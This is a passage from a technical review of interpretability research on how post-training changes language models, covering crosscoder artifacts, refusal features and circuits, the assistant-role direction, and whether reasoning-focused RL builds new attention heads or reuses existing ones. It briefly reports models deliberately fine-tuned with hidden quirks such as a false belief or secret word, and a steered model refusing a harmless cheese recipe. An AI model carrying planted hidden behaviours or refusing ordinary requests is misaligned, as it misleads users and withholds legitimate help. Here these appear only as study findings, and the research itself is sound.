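One way a crosscoder can make a shared concept look chat-only is complete shrinkage. If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, the sparsity penalty can shrink its base direction to zero. Suppose the right lengths are 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model, and the penalty shortens every direction by 0.5. The crosscoder then learns lengths of 0.5 and 0, and the relative norm rises from 0.75 to 1, the value for a chat-only concept. But post-training only doubled the concept's strength, which is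 a case of gating.

The other error, latent decoupling, happens when both models have a concept but the crosscoder learns it as separate chat-only and base-only features. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is the same either way. It is 2 for a shared feature with a strength of 1 and two directions of length 1, and 2 in total for two one-sided features that each have a strength of 1 and one direction of length 1.

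In the Gemma crosscoder, 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. For those pairs, the two models seem to represent a concept the same way but activate it on different text, as in a trigger change.

To find the errors, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature's strengths and chat direction, and calculated the multiple β that best fitted the base model's vectors. They did the same for the chat model and divided one result by the other:

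$$\beta_j^{B}=\underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}}\sum_x\left\lVert \beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{C}-h^{B}(x)\right\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{B}}{\beta_j^{C}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the concept is missing from the base model's vectors whenever the feature is active, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. If the base model has the concept at 80% of the chat model's strength, but only half the time, the ratio is about 0.4. The researchers also calculated the ratio separately for the part of each vector that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it leaves out. A concept lost to shrinkage appears in the part left out, while one that the crosscoder learned twice appears in the rebuilt part.

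They then trained a second crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text (an average of 100 per token) and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalize a direction's length, so nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages duplicates, because a pair of one-sided features uses two of the kept activations where a shared feature would use one. In the table, "false" means that a feature's ratio was above 0.6.

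| Models compared | Apparently new features, original rule | False | Apparently new features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5-billion reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

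The other third of Gemma's 3,176 features weren't all new either. Only 13 had ratios below 0.2 for both parts of the vector, compared with 301 in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

BatchTopK favours shared features, so the zeros in the table don't mean that training changed nothing. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a chat-only feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. It can therefore leave out a real but modest feature that chat training added.

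### What survived in Gemma

Many of the 134 remaining features are easy to interpret, and they mostly concern what the user wants or whether the model should answer. Some respond to false statements by the user, jokes, or requests for a summary or a rewrite. Minder and colleagues tested their interpretations with pairs of similar prompts. The numbers in the table are feature strengths.

| Feature | Active on | Weak or inactive on |
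|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Information the model can't access | "What is the current gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | A question about building a bomb (76) | A hostile remark about French people (0) |
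| Stereotypes | A hostile remark about French people (48) | A question about building a bomb (0) |

At least five of the features are about refusal. Besides the two in the table, one responds to sensitive topics in general, one to harmful content in the user's message, and one to the model having just refused. They also affect what the model writes. When the researchers added the harmful-instructions feature to the question "How do I make cheese?", Gemma wrote that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotypes feature, its answer included a warning about harmful generalisations. In both cases it then discussed cheese-making anyway.

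About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the chat template's tokens. To test how much these positions matter, the researchers fed the base model's middle-layer vectors into the chat model's later layers and measured how far the next-word probabilities were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm closed 50% of the gap over the first few words of the answer, while adding the other half closed 6%. Replacing the base model's vectors with the chat model's only at the template tokens closed at least as much of the gap as adding the more chat-specific half.

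Much of what makes the start of an answer sound like an assistant therefore passes through the template positions, several of which come before the answer. Some of the features there may exist only because the base model had rarely or never seen a chat template. The crosscoder also misses a lot. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's vectors it couldn't rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than all its features did.

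Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different text. The scaling check uses the base model's vectors only from text where the feature is active in the chat model, so the ratio can be close to zero even if the base model uses the same direction on other text. "Chat-only" therefore means that the concept isn't active in the base model on the text where it is active in the chat model. Chat training may have changed only which text activates it.

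### Two later crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, try to correct the bias towards shared features by reserving part of the feature list for each model. A feature reserved for one model can't help to rebuild the other's vectors, so training doesn't push it to become shared.

They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 5% of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their crosscoder found more of these exclusive concepts than the standard one did, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They accept the extra errors in safety work, where they consider missing a difference worse than checking a false alarm. But the extra errors are not worth it when trying to show that post-training created a concept, because false alarms are then the main problem.

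The reserved features have a base direction of exactly zero by design, so their relative norm can't show whether they are exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used another test on the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They trained a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's to translate each feature. They then strengthened the feature in its own model and the translation in the other model, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. Reserved features more often had effects that didn't transfer. One in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. This test compares two separately trained families, so it doesn't show how well the method would distinguish a base model from its own assistant version.

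The other variant is for small changes within one family. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' vectors:

$$L_{\Delta}=\left\lVert (h^{F}-h^{B})-\sum_{j\in N} f_j\,(d_j^{F}-d_j^{B})\right\rVert^2$$

F is the fine-tuned model, and *N* is the set of features not reserved as shared. Shared features can't contribute to the sum, so the features in *N* must account for whatever fine-tuning changed.

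Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with one to nine billion parameters, each trained to have a narrow quirk, such as a false belief or a secret word. In each model, they checked whether strengthening or weakening the three features with the highest relative norm changed the quirk. The method did better than other methods based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as simpler methods that don't use them, so a crosscoder isn't always necessary.

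They also strengthened the same directions in the model before fine-tuning. If the quirk appears there too, fine-tuning probably only made an existing direction active. This test addresses the question that Minder and colleagues had to leave open, though most of the starting models were already assistants.

### From particular harms to a refusal

A crosscoder lists features but doesn't show how they interact. Attribution graphs show some of these interactions for refusal. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refused because the mixture produces a toxic gas. It will advertise either product on its own, so to refuse, it has to recognise that the combination is dangerous.

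The researchers traced the refusal back from its first word, "I", and then looked at how the features involved connect across prompts in general. The mechanism they describe has three stages:

1. The words of the request activate features for particular dangers. These features respond mostly to ordinary documents, such as a text about a security flaw.
2. The danger features activate more general "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of harm but mainly when a user in a conversation asks for something.
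3. The harmful-request features activate refusal features in later layers, which favour the opening words of a refusal.

Harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between the user's message and the assistant's turn, where the model has access to the whole request. Gemma's refusal features are also active largely on template tokens.

Several dozen features regularly influenced refusal across 200 varied harmful prompts. These features formed loose groups, so the mechanism is more complicated than a single switch between answering and refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes four refusal directions, each producing a different style of refusal.

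Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned about different kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connected the features for these harms to the general harmful-request features. One reason is that the features for specific harms respond to text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones respond to conversations. Another is that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But a dictionary can learn only the features that its training text activates, so if that text contains few refusals, the dictionary will miss refusal features whether or not fine-tuning created them.

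*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) argues that base models also refuse, so the behaviour is not entirely new after chat training. A comment on the article attributes the more eloquent refusals of recent base models partly to ChatGPT's answers in their pretraining data. A base model might therefore have learned to refuse from another company's assistant.

Fine-tuning could plausibly assemble a general feature from older, specific ones, and the Gemma results fit this explanation. They also fit the alternative that the base model already had a general feature, which chat training made respond to users. Distinguishing between the two would require tracing the connections in both a base model and its assistant version.

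### The assistant role

Post-training also teaches the model to respond as one particular character, the assistant, whereas base models learn to continue text by all sorts of speakers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines how this character relates to others in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, pirate and ghost, with five different prompts for each role. They averaged the middle-layer vectors over the answers to get a vector for each role. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the model's default character was close to the second end. The assistant axis is a simpler version of this direction:

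$$a=\text{average}(x\mid\text{default assistant})-\text{average}(x\mid\text{other roles})$$

To see how much of this came from pretraining, the researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers that the assistant version had written. The main directions were almost identical in the two versions. This shows that the base model represents the differences between the roles. But a pirate's written answer is easy to tell from a consultant's, so the result doesn't show that the base model would answer as a consultant itself.

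In a more informative steering experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". With stronger steering, the completions more often described the speaker as a therapist, consultant or similar professional, and less often mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" more often used words such as "friendly" and "helpful".

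The direction therefore already had a related meaning before post-training, so post-training probably did not build the assistant character from nothing. But in the base models the direction stood for helpful people, not an AI system, and Lu and colleagues infer that the link with being an AI came later.

Lu and colleagues also found that post-training ties a model only loosely to this character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. So how far a model adopts the assistant role depends on how it processes each prompt, and isn't fixed in the trained weights.

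A short Anthropic note from August 2025 traces one case in which the prompt replaces the default character. When the prompt said "You are a preschool student", Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it didn't know the square root of 27 and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the right answer when the prompt assigned no role or made it a graduate student. In the attribution graph, the words "preschool student" activate features for young children and then for speaking as a child, and these features strengthen an "I don't know" feature. A feature for problems that are hard to solve also contributes. That feature is inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answers even in the preschool role.

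The role can therefore determine whether the model uses knowledge it has. Strengthening one of the child features made Haiku answer "I'm 5 years old!" when asked its age. Anthropic presents the note as preliminary, and it covers only one graph.

### Six ways of training on preferences

Different post-training methods might leave different marks on a model's features, even when the data are similar. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, 2026) compared six methods that learn from preferences, using three models with three to four billion parameters each. They trained a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, using the model's vector at the last token of each answer. They took better classification to mean that the model represents the preference more clearly.

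| Method | What it learns from | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scores for the model's own answers | Little change |
| GRPO | Scores relative to other answers to the same prompt | Clearer preferences |
| KTO | Single answers marked good or bad | Clearest preferences |
| SimPO | Pairs of answers, without DPO's frozen copy | Little change |
| DPO | Pairs of answers | Less clear in Llama and Qwen |
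| ORPO | Pairs of answers, combined with SFT | Less clear in Llama and Qwen |

In a crosscoder comparison, DPO seemed to rotate the directions of shared features and ORPO seemed to weaken them, which might explain the last two results. The effects varied between model families, so even if they are real, none is a general property of a method.

The study provides little evidence about how chat training creates an assistant, because the models it calls "base" had already been instruction-tuned. The training also changed only the attention matrices, through LoRA, so the MLPs' weights stayed the same. The classifier's vectors come from the end of finished answers, so they are poor evidence of how the models process a prompt, though the crosscoders did use the prompt's last token. Sinha and colleagues also note that they didn't test whether any of the features affect behaviour.

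Its feature dictionaries are another weakness. Each sparse autoencoder had 4,096 features and trained on 200,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues' crosscoders had 73,728 features and trained on about 200 million. At the stated batch size, 200,000 tokens is about 98 training steps. The learning rate was supposed to increase gradually over the first 100 steps, so training would have ended before the rate reached its full value.

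Some of the reported details are also inconsistent. The study follows a feature numbered 15,132, which is impossible in a dictionary of 4,096 features. It also reports that ORPO lowered a feature's typical activation by 400%, but these activations can't be negative, so they can fall by at most 100%.

ORPO also badly damaged Llama, whose average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Llama's weakened features may therefore reflect that damage rather than how ORPO teaches preferences. None of the other five methods changed any model's average by more than 0.3 points, so it is unclear whether the feature differences they produced matter.

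## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: new heads or reused ones

If any part of post-training builds new circuits, it is probably the training that teaches models to reason. This training gets a model to write long solutions, check its steps and drop approaches that fail, and it can make the model much more accurate. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise the base model Qwen3-4B's score on 500 competition-style mathematics problems from 26% to 77%.

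Researchers explain such gains in two ways: training builds new components, or it mainly reuses old ones. If it builds new ones, some heads that matter in the trained model should be unable to do the same job in the base model. If it mainly reuses old ones, the base model should already be able to carry out each reasoning step, and fail because it doesn't start the steps at the right moments. A signal that starts them should then close most of the gap between the two models.

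Whether a model forms new heads or reuses existing ones may also depend on how it was trained. In distillation, a kind of SFT, the model imitates solutions written by a stronger reasoning model, while in RLVR it learns from its own solutions. For both methods, these experiments mainly concern how models process written reasoning rather than the prompt.

### Heads that enter the circuit

The case for new heads rests largely on *Thinking Sparks!* by Park, Jeong and Kang (2025). They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and used EAP-IG to trace its circuit on AIME problems. They kept the top 5,000 edges, then dropped those that scored below 0.1, which left 56 of the model's 336 heads. They call a head "emergent" if it is in a trained model's circuit but not in the starting model's.

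| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same problems | 19 |
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | 20 |

About two thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit after distillation. During SFT, about half of the emergent heads appeared within 100 steps, and most of them remained. During reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. The small number of heads in the last two rows may be specific to Qwen, because reinforcement learning added many more in Llama 3.2 1B.

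The cut-off makes "emergent" a weak term. If a head's strongest edge scores 0.09 before training and 0.11 after, the head counts as emergent although its effect rose by only about a fifth. Park and colleagues also give each head a graded score, which is, apart from a tiny constant,

$$E=\frac{I_{\text{after}}-I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}}+I_{\text{before}}}$$

where *I* is the head's share of the total importance in the circuit. A head whose share doubles scores 0.33, and a head with no importance before training scores 1. This could separate strengthened heads from new ones. But the researchers apply the cut-off before adding up importance, so a head that was just below it also starts from zero and scores 1.

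The two circuits also come from different clean prompts. The starting model's clean prompt contained the opening of its own answer, such as "To determine the molecular", and its corrupted prompt contained the opening of the reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning model, the two were swapped. A single unchanged model might well have different circuits for these two tasks. Park and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B supports this objection. That model has a template setting that turns written reasoning on or off. With the same weights, its circuit had many more heads when reasoning was off, so heads can enter a circuit without any training.

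The distilled model poses a further problem because DeepSeek trained it from the Qwen2.5-Math base model, but it was compared with the instruction-tuned version. Some of its 32 emergent heads may therefore reflect what instruction tuning changed in that version.

### What happens without them

Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting five to ten of them to zero in the distilled models. The table gives scores on AIME and on AMC, an easier mathematics competition.

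| Heads removed | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Only in the starting model's circuit | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| From a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

AIME has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. On AMC, removing the smaller model's old heads lowered its score more than removing its emergent ones. The larger model did better on AIME without its emergent heads. In a small trial that replaced heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, removing either group lowered the smaller model's AMC score from about 60 to about 50. None of these results suggests that the emergent heads specialise in reasoning.

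Removing about ten heads that emerged during SFT cut scores on every benchmark almost to zero. However, the scores that Park and colleagues list for the intact model are those of the starting model, before SFT. This suggests that they removed the heads from the starting model. If so, the heads were already essential before the training that supposedly created them.

Park and colleagues say that their reasoning heads were negligible in the base model, unlike the box-tracking heads that Prakash and colleagues studied. The experiments by Park and colleagues show that training changes which heads pass a cut-off, but they don't establish that the reasoning heads were idle before training.

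### Steering a base model through a solution

The most direct test of reuse is to make a base model reason without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models:

1. Use a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking.
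2. For each category, train a vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would write next. The vector is added to the residual stream about 37% of the way through the layers.
3. Let the base model write a solution. Wherever the two models prefer different tokens, use the reasoning model's activations to choose a category, and add its vector to the base model.

Three of the reasoning models come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison. The table gives their scores on the 500 mathematics problems.

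| Training of the reasoning model | Base model | Base model with vectors | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three sets of problems, the vectors recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained with reinforcement learning alone, and 11% for the five trained wholly or partly by SFT. The 76% somewhat overstates the effect, because the smallest model's gap on the harder problems was only about nine points. On those problems, the 7B and 32B models recovered 49% to 60%.

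The vectors acted on only 5% to 12% of tokens in the models trained with reinforcement learning. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random vectors, accuracy fell below the base model's. Choosing the category at random still recovered 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method in the same two models. Part of the recovery therefore doesn't depend on inducing the right kind of step.

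This is good evidence that base models can already carry out many of the steps, but weaker evidence about what determines when a trained model takes them, because the reasoning model still processes every token and controls when to intervene. If reinforcement learning had built new heads to control that timing, the experiment would use them without revealing them. Experiments that insert a trained model's tokens into a base model's answer have the same limitation.

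The low recovery for distilled models also has two possible explanations. Distillation may add steps that the base model can't perform, as Venhoff and colleagues conclude, or their method for training vectors may fail to find the right ones. They acknowledge the second possibility.

### An old direction with a new effect

One of the distilled models for which the vectors recovered almost nothing is based on Llama 3.1 8B. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how this distilled model backtracks, meaning that it abandons one line of reasoning for another. They ran both the base and distilled models on solutions that the distilled model had written. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking and subtracted the average over the full solutions.

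The resulting directions in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, about as effectively as its own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

So the base model already had the direction, but its later layers don't turn it into backtracking. The distilled model's later layers must do so, because the direction doesn't raise the score of "wait" by itself. This looks more like rewiring, or a new component that reads an existing signal, than like gating. It also fits the low recovery that Venhoff and colleagues found for this pair, since steering can't produce a response that the base model lacks.

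The direction explains only part of the behaviour. It was present in much of the text where the model didn't backtrack, and absent in some places where it did. Adding random noise also made the distilled model write "wait" somewhat more often. Because this model learned by distillation, the result doesn't show how reinforcement learning produces backtracking.

### Two kinds of training from the same start

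Venhoff and colleagues mostly compared models that other developers had trained on different data. Shi and colleagues controlled for this by training two versions of each starting model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on a stronger model's full solutions and the other with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B.

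| Test | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition-style mathematics | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Common-sense questions | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 |
| School science questions | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 |

In a crosscoder comparison of the models' middle layers, many features were almost exclusive to the SFT model, and some to the base model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer features of either kind, even though it improved mathematical performance more. The same contrast appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

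These crosscoders used the length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticised, so many of the features that Shi and colleagues attribute to SFT may not be new. The learning rate was also 50 times higher for SFT, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the size of the training steps.

Shi and colleagues then asked why training on mathematics helped with other subjects. They took five sets of general questions and kept those that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. In Qwen3-4B, 50 features were more active in the trained model on all five sets, and in Qwen2.5-7B, 16 were. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Fixing them at a high value made the base models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

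If these features are responsible, the result favours reuse, since the base model's later layers could already act on them. But because of the selection, the trained model's score could only fall and the base model's could only rise. On a question with four options, a model that switches from its wrong answer to a random other option will be right a third of the time. The gains on one four-option test were 36% and 12.5%, so the experiment needs a comparison with random features.

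*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* makes a similar comparison for circuits, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on science questions. When the models had improved only a little, SFT and reinforcement learning had disturbed the existing circuits about equally. As SFT continued to improve the model on the new task, it reached a "breaking point" and heavily reorganised the old circuits, while reinforcement learning left them comparatively stable. SFT learned the new task faster, however. The final circuits had about 265 heads after SFT and 295 after reinforcement learning.

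The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its circuits even though its output probabilities had moved further from the starting model's. This is further evidence that changes in word choice are a poor measure of changes in processing. It also fits poorly with *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which found that a model forgets more the further its output probabilities on the new task move from the original ones. That may hold for the tasks they studied, but it evidently isn't a general rule about circuits.

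Training that preserves circuits can still strengthen them. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, using mathematics questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. The study estimated the strength of the connections between whole attention layers and MLPs. In the three pairs trained with the reinforcement learning methods PPO or GRPO, the connections were generally stronger after training, and importance was spread more evenly over them. At one setting, the average strength rose by 19% in a DeepSeek model and by 14% in a Mistral model. In the pair trained with DPO, the changes were weak or inconsistent.

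The pattern did not fully hold on college mathematics, where the average strength in the DeepSeek model fell slightly at three of the four answer lengths tested. The only DPO pair also came from a different series of models, so the difference may not be due to DPO. Still, gating predicts stronger connections, and the reinforcement learning stage also seemed to strengthen attention to hints in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. If importance were spread more evenly across heads, more of them would pass a fixed cut-off like the one Park and colleagues used, even if none of those heads were new.

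### What sparse weight updates imply

Reinforcement learning also changes fewer weights than SFT, which might suggest that it leaves most circuits unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for SFT.

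Part of the difference comes from how computers store weights. Most models use bfloat16, a format with about two to three significant digits. As *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains, rounding erases an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. An update of 0.001 therefore changes a weight of 0.01 but not a weight of 0.5. Reinforcement learning usually uses a low learning rate, so rounding erases more of its updates.

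In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a count designed for this format and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Most of the sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. But rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the training software adds up small updates in a more precise copy of the weights.

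The training data also strongly affect how many weights change. SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged in other models. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that, whichever method is used, updates are sparse mainly when the training text resembles what the model would already write.

A sparse update can still affect every circuit. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread almost evenly across all layers and nearly all weight matrices. One head's query matrix in OLMo 2 7B has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights, so if an update changes a fifth of them, it changes about 105,000.

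Small changes to many weights can also add up. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, and training moves a fifth of the weights by 0.001, each in the direction that raises the sum. If every input has a size of 1, the sum rises by about 0.8, which could activate a neuron that was just below its threshold. The toxicity bypass that Lee and colleagues found was an effect of this kind.

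The weights that change don't necessarily form a circuit either. Where the updates fall depends on how the numbers are arranged in the matrices as well as on what the model computes. When Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices in a way that left its outputs the same, the updates no longer fell in the same places. Two other results do suggest the weights might form a circuit. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the weights that had changed in full training and got almost the same model. Two runs with different random seeds also changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 61% where chance would give 37%.

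*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that SFT changes the output layer substantially and RLVR does not. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by changing how the output layer scores words, although small changes there could still add up to a large effect.
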